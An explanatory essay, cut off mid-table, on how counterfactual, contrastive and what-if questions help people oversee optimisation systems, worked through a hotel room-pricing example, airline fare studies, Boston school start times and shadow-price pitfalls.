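# Counterfactual "what if" explanations for human oversight of optimised decision systems

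## How optimised decision systems work and what a "what if" question asks

An optimised decision system is software that searches a set of options and picks or recommends the one that scores best on a stated measure, within stated limits. Hotels and airlines use such systems to decide how many rooms or seats to sell cheaply. Hospitals use them to schedule operations, railways to draw up timetables, and aid agencies to fill food baskets at the lowest cost. The people responsible for these decisions often did not build the model. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of clinicians who approve surgical schedules and planners who allocate disaster relief. The decisions then affect patients, workers and citizens.

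A "what if" question lets a person examine a recommendation without reading the code. The person changes something in the inputs or the recommendation and looks at what else has to change.

### From data to a decision

An optimised decision system usually starts with data, such as three years of hotel bookings. A forecasting model turns the data into estimates, such as how many guests will want a room at full price on a given Friday. A second program, the solver, uses the estimates to search for the option that scores best. A reviewer, the person who oversees the system, then accepts, changes or rejects the result. Reviewers can also step in earlier, for example by correcting a forecast that leaves out the effect of a trade fair.

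The objective is the measure that the solver maximises or minimises, such as expected revenue or total cost. Expected revenue is the average revenue over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a room that sells for €200 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stands empty has an expected revenue of €120. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, such as a capacity limit. A parameter is a numerical input to the system, such as a price, a cost or a demand forecast.

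In symbols, write x for the option and θ for all the parameters together. The system solves

maximise f(x, θ) subject to gᵢ(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every i,

where f is the objective and each gᵢ is a constraint. (Minimising a cost is the same problem with the sign of f reversed.) Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, work with a degree planner for university students that has this shape. There x records which subject the student takes in which semester. The objective is the distance between the skills that the plan teaches and the skills that the student's preferred job requires, and the solver makes it as small as it can. The constraints fix the number of credits per semester, put prerequisites first, and keep a subject out of any semester in which the university does not teach it.

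The solver's guarantee covers only this formal problem. Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, warn that optimality can give "a false sense of explainability". Two modellers may describe the same real problem with different constraints, objectives or estimates, and each will get a different optimal answer. Even specialists find the solver hard to understand. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, cites an interview study of fifteen optimisation developers by Lawless and colleagues, who describe the solver as a "magical box" that people trust without being able to tell why it gives a particular answer.

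People also cannot check every answer by hand. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) describes how a large airline can run thousands of flights a day and serve hundreds of thousands of origin–destination pairs at dozens of prices each, and it faces the same problem for each of hundreds of days ahead. Most systems therefore make routine decisions automatically and alert a human analyst to intervene when conditions look unusual. Van Ryzin and Talluri think that most people are not good at the routine decisions, even after years of experience, but they would still leave some decisions to humans.

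### A hotel with 100 rooms

Revenue management, the practice of controlling prices and availability to raise revenue, includes a problem small enough to solve on paper. A hotel has 100 rooms to sell for one night, at €200 full price or €120 discounted. There are enough discount customers to fill the hotel, and they book before the full-price customers. The hotel forecasts full-price demand as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, so on about two nights in three, between 30 and 50 full-price customers will want a room. The hotel has to decide how many rooms to refuse to discount customers before it knows how many full-price customers will come.

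Ken Littlewood of the airline BOAC solved this problem for aircraft seats in a 1972 conference paper, which a journal later reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005). The paper introduced the idea of maximising a flight's revenue instead of its number of passengers. The choice of objective matters for a hotel too. If the objective were only to fill the hotel, it would sell all 100 rooms at a discount and take €12,000.

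The derivation compares a certain sale with a possible one. Suppose x rooms are still free and a discount customer asks for one. If the hotel says yes, it earns €120. If it says no, it will sell that last, xth room at €200 only if at least x full-price customers appear. Write D for full-price demand and P for probability. Refusing is then worth 200 × P(D ≥ x) on average, and the hotel should refuse when

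200 × P(D ≥ x) > 120, or equivalently P(D ≥ x) > 120/200 = 0.6.

This is Littlewood's rule, which holds a room back while the chance of selling it at full price exceeds the discount price divided by the full price. With 100 rooms free, the chance is almost zero, so the hotel takes the discount booking. Each sale leaves fewer rooms and raises the chance. When 38 rooms remain, the chance is 57.9% and the 38th room is worth €115.85 if the hotel keeps it, so the hotel still sells at a discount. When 37 remain, the chance is 61.8% and the room is worth €123.58, so discount sales stop. The system therefore holds back 37 rooms and sells up to 63 at a discount.

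If demand is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the number of rooms to hold back is μ + zσ, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − 120/200 = 0.4. Here z is about −0.253, so the formula gives about 37.5, which the hotel rounds down to 37. The result is below the mean of 40 because the discounted price is more than half the full price. A discount of more than 50% would put it above the mean.

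The 63 discounted rooms bring in €7,560. Of the 37 others the hotel sells 34.3 on average, since some nights demand falls short, and those bring in about €6,866. The total is about €14,426. Other choices do worse:

| Rooms held back | Discount revenue | Expected full-price revenue | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €12,000 | €0 | €12,000 |
| 30 | €8,400 | €5,833 | €14,233 |
| 37 | €7,560 | €6,866 | €14,426 |
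| 40 | €7,200 | €7,202 | €14,402 |
| 50 | €6,000 | €7,833 | €13,833 |
| 100 | €0 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

Near the top the differences are tiny. A manager who prefers a round 40 gives up €24 a night on average.

These figures depend on assumptions that van Ryzin and Talluri discuss. The model has discount demand arrive first, which they call something of a worst case, because if full-price customers came first, the hotel could accept everyone in order of arrival. It leaves out cancellations. It also assumes that nobody willing to pay €200 ever takes a €120 room because one is on offer, though they say plainly that customers do not behave like this. Finally, the model maximises average revenue and ignores how much revenue varies. They defend this for firms that make the same kind of decision every day, since good and bad nights even out.

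### Three kinds of question

In what-if analysis, a reviewer changes an input and runs the system again to see the new decision. In symbols, θ becomes θ′ and the solver finds the best x again. Suppose a conference comes to town and the mean of the full-price forecast rises from 40 to 50. The system now holds back 47 rooms, with an expected value of about €15,226. The input can also be a limit. For example, Fellahi's software library lets a user loosen a constraint by a chosen amount, or remove it, and compare the new solution with the old one.

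A counterfactual explanation works backwards from a decision that the system did not make to the smallest change in inputs that would have produced it, so the questioner fixes the result and solves for θ′. Any one of three changes would have led the hotel to hold back 40 rooms: a discounted price just under €100, a full price just over €240, or a mean forecast just over 42.5. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a euro of price against a guest in the forecast, and the hotel's model does not specify that weighting.

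A contrastive question has the form "why this option rather than that one?" An example is "why hold back 37 rooms rather than 50?" The questioner keeps the inputs the same and forces the system to take the other option to see what goes wrong. With 50 rooms held back, expected revenue drops by €593. The chance that at least 50 full-price customers appear is only 16%, so the 50th room is worth about €32 if the hotel holds it and €120 if it doesn't.

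In larger problems the other option may break a constraint, and a good answer identifies which one. The answer may also explain that the option serves the objective less well. For example, a student who asks the degree planner of Lera-Leri and colleagues why it recommends Cybersecurity instead of Computational Finance would learn that the finance course is an elective whose skills are irrelevant to the desired job, while the security course builds a skill the job requires.

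The same complaint can be answered in different ways. Goerigk and colleagues imagine a district that asks why a health authority has opened no facility there. Their answer is counterfactual: with a population 10% higher, the district would have had its facility. This shows the district how far it was from getting one. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, discuss the same complaint and suggest a second reply. The authority can force the model to open a centre in the district, optimise everything else, and report how much access to health care falls overall. The district then learns how its facility would affect everyone else. Kurtz and colleagues advocate using both replies, partly because the second is usually much easier to compute.

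They call that second calculation "what-if scenario analysis", although by the definitions above it answers a contrastive question. The literature uses these labels loosely. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021), on models that process language, classes "why did the model predict P instead of Q" as a counterfactual question. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) does the reverse, listing a minimal change of input under contrastive explanations. Miller draws the clearest distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation. In Miller's account, people explain an event relative to another event that they expected but that did not happen. Miller calls the expected event, which a contrastive question names, the foil, and keeps "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which the cause did not occur. When a method is unfamiliar,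 it is safer to check whether it changes the inputs or the options than to rely on its label.

Krarup and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), collected 168 questions that people asked about automatically generated plans in three domains. They classed 89.9% as contrastive and local, meaning that the question compared one particular part of the plan with an alternative. The sample consisted mostly of "why" questions, so it is poor evidence of how often a working reviewer would rather change an input and see the result.

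### Where the questions come from

The confusion over labels is partly historical. What-if analysis belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, where sensitivity analysis has long examined how changes in the data affect an optimal solution. Kurtz and colleagues trace the related idea of treating parameters as variables to George Dantzig's 1963 work. They also note that sensitivity analysis and counterfactual explanations have different aims. Sensitivity analysis finds how far a parameter can move without changing the optimal solution. In the hotel example, 37 rooms remains optimal at any discounted price between roughly €116 and €123.50. A counterfactual explanation looks for the nearest point beyond such a range that yields a particular different decision.

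Counterfactual explanation came from machine learning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions about individuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They acknowledged earlier related work, including rule-based programs such as the medical system MYCIN, whose stated reasons are easy to rephrase as "if this had been otherwise" sentences. Korikov and colleagues applied the idea to optimisation in 2021, at first only for changes in the objective's parameters. Later work, including that of Kurtz and colleagues, also covered changes to the numbers in the constraints.

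### The reviewer and the person affected

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the loan applicant, rather than the bank officer, understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change before trying again. The optimisation papers also focus on the people affected by decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) starts from a patient who does not get an earlier surgery date. Kurtz (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations and Mathematical Optimization*, lists a railway employee who asks why the new timetable means three Saturdays of work in a row, and a parent who asks why school now starts earlier.

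None of these people controls the system. Kurtz and colleagues separate the decision maker, who has the data and the model and puts the decision into effect, from the stakeholder, whom the decision affects. Their main example is a supplier from whom the World Food Programme buys nothing. The supplier wants to know what price cut would get the product into the food basket, and wants an answer based on things a supplier can change. That figure alone is of little use to a Programme official who has to approve the basket and needs to know whether the model's nutritional requirements and prices are right, and how much more a different basket would cost. Lumbreras and Ciller (2025), in *Interpretable Optimization*, similarly say that decision-makers need the trade-offs, constraints and alternatives along with the optimal solution. Sometimes one person has both roles, like the student who chooses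 whether to follow a degree plan and then has to take the courses.

When the hotel's system turns away the 64th discount customer, the customer and the reviewer need different explanations. It is useful for the customer to know that an earlier request would have succeeded. The reviewer needs to know that the system would have released one more discounted room if the mean forecast had been 39.5 instead of 40. The refusal therefore depends on a difference of half a guest in an estimate with a standard deviation of ten.

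## What a single objective such as expected revenue leaves out

The hotel's system holds back 37 rooms because no other number gives a higher expected revenue. A manager may also care about how much revenue varies around the average, what happens after the night being booked, harm to people who don't appear in the calculation, and fairness between guests, but the model leaves these out. It also assumes the forecast is correct.

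### Bad nights

A hotel that sells all 100 rooms at a discount earns €12,000 every night. Under the optimal policy, only the €7,560 from discounted rooms is certain. On about 4% of nights, 22 or fewer full-price guests come and the hotel takes less than €12,000.

| Rooms held back | Expected revenue | Chance of earning less than €12,000 | Average over the worst tenth of nights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
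| 0 | €12,000 | 0% | €12,000 |
| 22 | €13,731 | 0.4% | €13,474 |
| 30 | €14,233 | 1.4% | €12,890 |
| 37 | €14,426 | 3.8% | €12,050 |
| 50 | €13,833 | 16% | €10,490 |

A hotel that holds back 22 rooms instead of 37 earns €695 less a night on average, but about €1,424 more on the worst tenth of nights. Ranking the two options by expected revenue puts 37 above 22 and doesn't show this trade-off.

Van Ryzin and Talluri defend maximising average revenue for firms that make the same decision every day, and the arithmetic supports them. If nights are independent, the optimal policy brings in about €5.27 million a year with a standard deviation of only about €18,400, less than half a per cent of the total. The defence is weaker for a decision that a firm makes once, or for an owner whose business may not survive a bad month. It also fails if bad nights cluster, as they would in a recession.

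### Later bookings and other people's losses

The model covers a single night, so it leaves out the possibility that a discount customer whom the hotel turns away may book elsewhere next time too. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023), a study of the pricing system at the fashion retailer Zara, cites earlier research on why firms depart from prices that look optimal, with reasons including the loss of future customers and how people see the brand.

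Suppose each refusal costs the hotel €20 in later bookings. Refusing then pays only if 200 × P(D ≥ x) − 20 > 120, so the chance of selling the room at full price must exceed 0.7 instead of 0.6, and the system holds back 34 rooms. If a refusal costs €80 or more, the hotel should never refuse anyone. This cost is hard to estimate because booking records rarely show who gave up on the hotel.

A single objective can also harm people whose interests it leaves out. The hotel-comparison site Trivago told Australian consumers that it would help them find the best deal. Mondaq's *When Systems Decide* reports that Trivago's ranking algorithm gave significant weight to which booking site paid it the most per click, so it often failed to highlight the cheapest rate. The Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The court penalised the company for misleading consumers and did not forbid ranking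 by fees, but travellers lost out because the algorithm's objective left out the price they paid.

One firm's pricing algorithm can harm even the customers of other firms. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that algorithmic pricing can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that one firm with a superior algorithm is enough to start this. The higher prices would appear as a gain in a hotel's expected revenue.

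### Fairness and the Dutch study of air fares

Expected revenue does not depend on which guests pay the higher price. Two guests in identical rooms may pay €120 and €200, and in the hotel model the guests who pay full price are those who book late. Some of them are on business trips, while others may be visiting a relative in hospital.

Airlines have priced in this way for decades, which is one reason the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), chose to study them in draft findings published in September 2026. According to Metro's *Vliegtickets veranderen tot 35 keer van prijs* (2026), airlines offer seats on the same flight at an average of 30 to 35 different prices over the selling period, and one ticket in three costs at least 40% more than the average. Fares fall gradually until about two months before departure, then rise sharply. The late rise fits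 Littlewood's rule, under which airlines hold seats for people who book late and pay more. The two-price model does not explain the earlier fall.

Customers see little more than the price. Metro reports that Dutch companies do not have to disclose which factors affect a price, or even that they use dynamic pricing. Some 46% of travellers think that their earlier searches affect the fare and 25% think that their device does, but the ACM found that neither does. A traveller who clears the browser's cookies and searches again is running a what-if test on an input that the airline's system does not use. If the fare has meanwhile changed for another reason, it will seem that clearing the cookies changed it.

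IamExpat's *One flight, 35 prices* reports that the regulator, the ACM, looked for fares tailored to individuals and found them only in loyalty programmes that customers choose to join. Most of the differences in fares therefore come from when people buy. The ACM thinks this can harm vulnerable consumers more, since some cannot wait for a lower fare and others find it difficult to judge when to book.

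The ACM does not treat algorithmic prices as bad in themselves. Cybernews' *Dutch competition regulator calls for transparency as algorithms take control of prices* notes that automation can cut costs and help companies manage capacity, which can lower prices. ACM chair Martijn Snoep told EenVandaag's *Kan ik een betere deal krijgen?* (2026) that weak demand can lower a dynamic price, but that people generally find it unjust to pay more than someone else. The figures show how widely fares differ, but not whether travellers as a group pay more than they would if every seat had one price.

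Snoep's larger worry, raised when the ACM (2025) announced the investigation, is that algorithms may get better at estimating the most each consumer would pay, which would leave people with less money for other things. Under the airline's objective this would be a pure gain, because the objective includes the company's extra revenue but not the passengers' loss.

The regulator wants companies to explain what drives their prices, which Snoep says a public debate requires (Darroch, 2026, *Market watchdog calls for transparency on AI in price setting*). A list of factors would dispel the cookie myth, but a passenger would need a counterfactual explanation to learn how much an earlier booking would have saved.

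### When the forecast is wrong

The hotel's model allows for chance in the number of guests but treats the mean of 40 and the standard deviation of 10 as certain. Suppose the true mean is 30, perhaps because a competitor has opened across the road. The system still holds back 37 rooms and reports an expected revenue of €14,426. The hotel actually earns €13,274 on average, and the share of nights below €12,000 rises from about 4% to about 22%. With the right forecast, the system would have held back 27 rooms and earned €352 more a night. The error costs nearly €129,000 over a year because it repeats every night instead of evening out as bad luck does.

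Automated prices can go wrong quickly when they react to each other. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention two failures of algorithms that tracked competitors' prices. One put a textbook on sale for $23 million. The other put thousands of products on sale for £0.01, and many small vendors lost money, some as much as £100,000.

Suppose one bookseller's program always sets its price 1% below a rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 25% above the first bookseller's. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $100 book passes $23 million after 58 rounds. Each rule might look sensible to the person who wrote it, but neither includes a maximum price, probably because no human seller would need one.

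### Whether an incomplete problem calls for explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness in the formal problem. People want safety, fairness and other things that they cannot fully define in advance, but a system can optimise only what somebody has written down, and testers can check only what they can define. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning respects those wishes.

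"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and account for it, whereas incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has measured. One of the paper's examples is a clinical system that is optimised to control cholesterol but ignores how likely patients are to keep taking the treatment. According to the paper, some systems need no explanation, such as ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, either because their errors have no significant consequences or because the problem is so well studied that people trust the results.

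The argument fits some of the hotel's omissions better than others. Bad nights are a matter of uncertainty, because the model already contains the whole distribution of demand but the objective uses only its average. A different formula for the objective can fix that, with no need for an explanation. The lost goodwill of refused guests and the new competitor across the road are cases of incompleteness.

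Explanation helps less with these gaps than the argument suggests, because an explanation computed from an incomplete model has the same gaps. When asked "why 37 rooms rather than 50?", the system answers that 50 would lose €593 in expected revenue, which is correct but leaves out guests who never return. A manager who knows the guests may notice that the answer covers only tonight's revenue, but a reviewer who knows only what is on the screen probably won't. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanation is one way to make the effects of gaps visible, and it seems to work only for people who know things the model leaves out.

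The exemptions are also harder to apply than they seem. Airline pricing is one of the most studied optimisation problems, but researchers validated the methods mainly on revenue, while the ACM's objections concern fairness and trust. Whether the problem counts as well studied therefore depends on the measure. Trivago's ranking worked much like an ad server, yet its consequences were significant enough to lead to a penalty of A$44.7 million.

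A need for explanation does not mean that suitable techniques exist. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers had no agreed meaning for "interpretability" and that most techniques then being studied did not fit the pressing problems of machine learning in practice.

### Two public plans

The obvious remedy for an objective that leaves things out is to add them. Boston's public schools tried this. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that many American school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools, and cites medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore built a model for Boston that dealt with bus costs and start times together.

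Kurtz and colleagues report that the plan would have saved an additional $12 million a year. Only 6% of high school students would have had to start before 8:00 a.m., compared with 74% at the time. On average, 15% of elementary school students would have finished after 4:00 p.m., down from 33%. But the plan would also have changed the start times of 85% of the schools, by a median of one hour. Some of the school communities that would have been worse off objected loudly, and the district did not carry out the plan.

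Dimitris Bertsimas, a member of the team, later told an audience that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", according to K-12 Dive. The parents who opposed the plan may have seen their own part of the picture accurately. City-wide percentages add up gains and losses across families, but a family that has to rearrange its working day does not benefit from another family's better morning. The plan had more than one objective, but all the figures in its favour were totals or averages.

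The district kept using the same team's work on bus routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the routing algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. Better routes save money without moving anyone's school day by an hour, which probably explains much of the difference.

Netherlands Railways used optimisation to create a completely new timetable, which it introduced in December 2006. The first versions of the work schedules caused unrest because each employee's days were nearly all alike, and staff called the schedules boring. Kurtz and colleagues write that employees accepted the new schedule after the planners changed the method to account for these concerns and explained the result better.

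Because the railway changed the schedule and the explanation together, nobody can tell from this account how much each contributed. The complaint was also easier to meet than Boston's. A planner can count the variety in a working week and put it in a model, and many employees wanted the same thing. In Boston, a later start at one school could require an earlier start at another if the two shared a bus. Kurtz and colleagues offer both cases as examples of people who needed counterfactual explanations. They also suggest, plausibly, that such explanations could help stakeholders negotiate, but neither case tested this.

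### Putting more into the model

A modeller can add a second aim in several standard ways, each of which leaves a different decision to a person. The functions f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on measure how well option x does on each aim.

A weighted sum turns the aims into one objective:

maximise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The weights are exchange rates between money and other outcomes. In the hotel, a weight of €20 on every discounted room sold has the same effect as the €20 cost of a refusal, and the system again holds back 34 rooms. For Boston, someone would have to say how many dollars it is worth to let one teenager start school after 8:00, and how many to spare one elementary school a one-hour change in its start time. People find it hard to choose such numbers, and even harder to defend them in public.

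Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two aims. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4, while one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5. No choice of weights gives the balanced plan the highest score, even though neither of the others beats it on both aims.

Alternatively, the modeller can keep one objective and put a limit on the other:

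maximise f₁(x) subject to f₂(x) ≥ ε.

Here a person chooses ε, the lowest acceptable score on the second aim. If the hotel insists on selling at least 70 rooms at a discount, the system holds back 30, and the limit costs €193 a night in expected revenue. Limits suit concerns about individuals better than sums do. Boston could have required that no school's start time move by more than 30 minutes, which would have ruled out the plan it rejected. The drawback is that such a limit rules out a change of 31 minutes however much it would save, but does not favour a change of 10 minutes over one of 30.

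The modeller can also compute every efficient option and leave the choice among them until later. An option x is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other permitted option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. In symbols, there is no permitted y with fᵢ(y) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every i and fⱼ(y) > fⱼ(x) for some j. If the hotel's aims are expected revenue and the number of discounted rooms, holding back any number of rooms from 0 to 37 is efficient. Holding back 38 or more gives less expected revenue and fewer discounted rooms than holding back 37, so the manager who preferred a round 40 was giving up some of both.

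This removes 63 of the 101 possible policies without anyone setting a weight. A person still has to decide beforehand which aims count and then choose among the other 38 policies. If the manager also wants to turn away as few full-price guests as possible, all 101 policies become efficient. With many aims, the efficient set can become too large to be of much use.

Risk-averse objectives deal with bad nights. One form subtracts a penalty for spread:

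maximise E[R(x)] − λ × SD[R(x)],

where R is revenue, E its expected value, SD its standard deviation and λ the size of the penalty. This treats an unusually good night as a fault in the same way as a bad one. Another form, conditional value at risk, avoids this by maximising the average over only the worst share α of outcomes. In the hotel, the last room held back stays empty when D < x. Among the worst share α of nights, this happens on a fraction P(D < x)/α of them, so holding the room back pays when

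200 × (1 − P(D < x)/α) > 120, or equivalently P(D < x) < 0.4α.

When α = 1, the formula covers every night and reduces to Littlewood's rule. When α = 0.1, the chance of an empty room must be below 4%, and the hotel holds back 22 rooms, which is the cautious policy in the table above. The choice of α depends on how bad a night the owner can afford, and the data cannot determine it.

These formulas still trust the forecast. Robust optimisation drops that assumption by choosing the option that does best in the worst case over a set U of possible parameters:

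maximise the minimum of f(x, θ) over all θ in U.

If the hotel believes only that mean demand is between 30 and 50, the worst case is 30, so the system holds back 27 rooms. This earns €352 more a night than holding back 37 if the mean is 30, and €358 less if it is 40. The width of U is a judgement about how wrong the forecasters might be, and a forecaster who had never thought of a new competitor would have made U too narrow.

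### The case for one objective

All these remedies add numbers that somebody has to choose, which makes the objective easier to manipulate. With expected revenue alone, an auditor can take the forecast and the prices, repeat the calculation and check whether 37 is right. If the objective also contains a weight for "guest mix" or "brand", a manager can adjust the weight until the system recommends what the manager already preferred. A vague aim can also hide discrimination, as when a hotel refuses certain groups of guests "to protect the atmosphere", an aim that nobody outside the hotel can test.

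Zara's experience supports some of this suspicion. Its system maximised revenue from clearance sales, and the managers who could overrule it had the same goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the managers paid too much attention to stock and speed of sales, as they had under the old method. The managers' departures from the system's prices were not due to costs or incentives that the system had missed. A manager's feeling that the software ignores something important may just come from habit.

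The same paper cites other companies where users departed from recommendations because the algorithm did leave out real costs, and where developers improved it once they understood why. It is hard to tell whether an algorithm has left out a real cost until someone states the missing concern as a number. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly observe that research on fairness and privacy became more rigorous once people had formal definitions. If a hotel manager wants to sell more discounted rooms because refused guests do not come back, the owner can ask what each refusal costs. If the answer is €20, the system holds back 34 rooms, and a later survey of refused guests can show whether €20 was too high.

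## Changing an input and running the system again

In a what-if analysis, the solver does the hard arithmetic, but a person has to express a hypothetical change in the world as a number in the model, then compare the new result with the old one. The person can make mistakes at either step.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the hotel's manager hears about a trade fair and asks what the system would do if eight more full-price guests wanted rooms. The model has no parameter for trade fairs, so the manager raises the closest one, the mean of the full-price forecast, from 40 to 48 and leaves the prices, the number of rooms and the standard deviation unchanged.

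The solver then applies Littlewood's rule to the new forecast. The formula μ + zσ gives 48 − 2.53 = 45.47, so the system holds back 45 rooms instead of 37 and sells 55 at a discount instead of 63. Discount revenue falls by €960 and expected full-price revenue rises by €1,600, so the expected total rises from €14,426 to €15,066.

That gain of €640 mixes the effect of the extra guests with the effect of the new decision. To separate them, the manager can work out what each plan earns under each forecast:

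| Rooms held back | Expected revenue if the mean is 40 | Expected revenue if the mean is 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | €14,426 | €14,823 |
| 45 | €14,204 | €15,066 |

If the fair brings eight more guests, the hotel earns about €400 more without changing its plan, and about €240 more again if it holds back 45 rooms. If the rumour is false, holding back 45 rooms costs €222. With only these two plans available, the manager should switch when the chance that the rumour is true is above about 48%. The usual what-if answer compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. A reviewer who sees only the resulting €640 can easily mistake it for the value of the new plan.

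The same procedure works for the other inputs. If the standard deviation doubles to 20, the system holds back 34 rooms and expected revenue drops by €774 a night, to €13,653. Average demand is unchanged, so the loss comes from the less precise forecast. This gives the manager a rough idea of what a better forecast might be worth.

### Shadow prices and how far they hold

A model with thousands of inputs has too many possible changes to try one by one. Linear optimisation, in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the decision variables, offers a shortcut. When the solver calculates the best plan, it also produces a shadow price for each constraint, which is the gain in the objective from relaxing that constraint by one unit. If V(b) is the best achievable value when a limit equals b, the shadow price is the slope of V at the current b. The hotel's model is not linear,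 but an extra room can be valued in a similar way. It is worth €120, because the system would still hold back 37 rooms and sell the extra one at a discount.

Fellahi works through a linear example. A factory earns a profit of 40 on a chair and 30 on a table. A chair takes two units of labour and one of material, a table takes one of labour and two of material, and the factory has 100 units of labour and 80 of material. With c chairs and t tables, neither of them negative, the problem is to

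maximise 40c + 30t subject to 2c + t ≤ 100 and c + 2t ≤ 80.

The best plan is 40 chairs and 20 tables. It uses up both resources and earns 2,200.

With one more unit of labour, the factory would make two-thirds of a chair more and one-third of a table less, using all the extra labour and the same amount of material. Profit would rise by 40 × 2/3 − 30 × 1/3 = 16.67, which is the shadow price of labour. The shadow price of material, calculated the same way, is 6.67. A planner who can buy one more unit of either resource for an extra 10 should therefore buy only the labour.

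Each profit figure also has a range within which the best plan stays the same. For chairs, that range is 15 to 60. If the profit on a chair rises from 40 to 55, the factory still makes 40 chairs and 20 tables, but earns 600 more. A reviewer who doubts the chair profit figure but is confident that the true value is within the range can therefore rely on the plan, but not on the profit forecast.

Shadow prices become inaccurate when the change is large. The figure of 16.67 holds only while labour stays between 40 and 160 units. At 160 units, the factory makes only chairs and has no material for more, so further labour adds no profit. A planner who multiplied 16.67 by 100 to estimate the effect of raising labour from 100 to 200 units would expect 1,667 more profit, but solving the problem again shows a gain of 1,000.

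Shadow prices can also fail when two limits change together, even if each stays inside its own range. Labour alone can fall to 40, and material alone can rise to 200. But if labour falls to 50 while material rises to 150, the shadow prices predict a profit of 1,833. The true figure is 1,500, because the factory now makes only tables and leaves a third of the material unused. In this small problem, the shadow prices hold exactly when the factory has no more than twice as much of one resource as of the other, a condition that two separate ranges cannot express. Fellahi cites Wendell's 1985 tolerance approach, which calculates how far several numbers can change at once.

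Shadow prices are even less reliable when decisions must be whole numbers. In another of Fellahi's examples, a firm assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest total cost, which is 43. Line A has three units of spare capacity, so in a linear problem its shadow price would be zero. Here, one more unit on line A cuts the cost to 41, because the line then has just enough room for a task that needs four units. Further units save nothing. With one unit less on line C, the firm can't assign all five tasks. If the firm could split tasks, the problem would have proper shadow prices, but line A's would be 0.5, even though the extra unit saves 2.

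Software does not always flag this. When Fellahi asked six programs for the shadow price in a whole-number problem, five returned nothing or an error. The sixth, the open-source solver HiGHS, returned 0.0, which a reader could easily take to mean extra capacity has no value.

Even in a linear problem, a constraint may have no single shadow price. Suppose a courier earns 5 per parcel, the van holds ten parcels, and the driver's shift also allows ten. Removing one place from the van reduces earnings by 5, but adding one doesn't increase them because the shift still allows only ten parcels. A solver may assign the whole 5 to the van's limit or the shift's limit, or split it between them. Fellahi ran three solvers on AFIRO, a standard test problem, and all three found the same optimal value. For one constraint, two gave a shadow price of −2.27 and the third gave 0.

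Fellahi's library, pyoptexplain, does not run analyses that it cannot justify. It records what is known about each model's structure. The structure counts as "verified" if the library has inspected it or the user entered it directly in matrix form, "asserted" if the user vouches for it, and "unknown" otherwise. The library provides shadow prices only if the problem is suitable and the chosen solver can supply them. It provides none for whole-number problems. A user can instead ask for the shadow prices of the version that allows fractions, labelled as such, or remove a limit and solve again to see how much the limit worsens the result. The library is less help with the courier's problem. A user can easily send one model to several solvers and see that they disagree, but someone who runs only one solver would apparently still see a single number.

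Solving the model again avoids all of these problems and takes almost no time for small models. On a linear model with 120 constraints and 150 variables, Fellahi measured 4 milliseconds for one solve and 18 milliseconds for ten scenarios on a modest computer. Shadow prices are more useful when each solve is slow, or for choosing which of a thousand limits to test by solving again.

### Answers about the model and answers about the world

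Solving again gives the right answer for the model, but that answer is right for the hotel only if the model captures cause and effect. Adding a room raises few problems because it does not change how many people want to stay. Raising a price is more of a problem because the price affects demand.

Suppose the manager asks, "What if we raised the full price to €250?" In the past, the hotel raised its price when it expected more guests. It charged €180 on quiet nights and had 34 full-price guests on average, and charged €220 on busy nights and had 46. A straight line through these two points rises by 0.3 guests per euro, so it predicts 55 guests at €250, but a higher price does not make people want a room more.

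Now suppose that each extra euro in fact drives away 0.4 guests. On a night halfway between quiet and busy, 40 people would pay €200 but only 20 would pay €250. The system's answer depends on which forecast it gets:

| How the forecast treats the price rise | Mean full-price demand at €250 | Rooms held back | Expected revenue according to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 40 | 40 | €16,203 |
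| Follows the line through past data | 55 | 55 | €18,153 |
| Uses the true effect | 20 | 20 | €13,603 |

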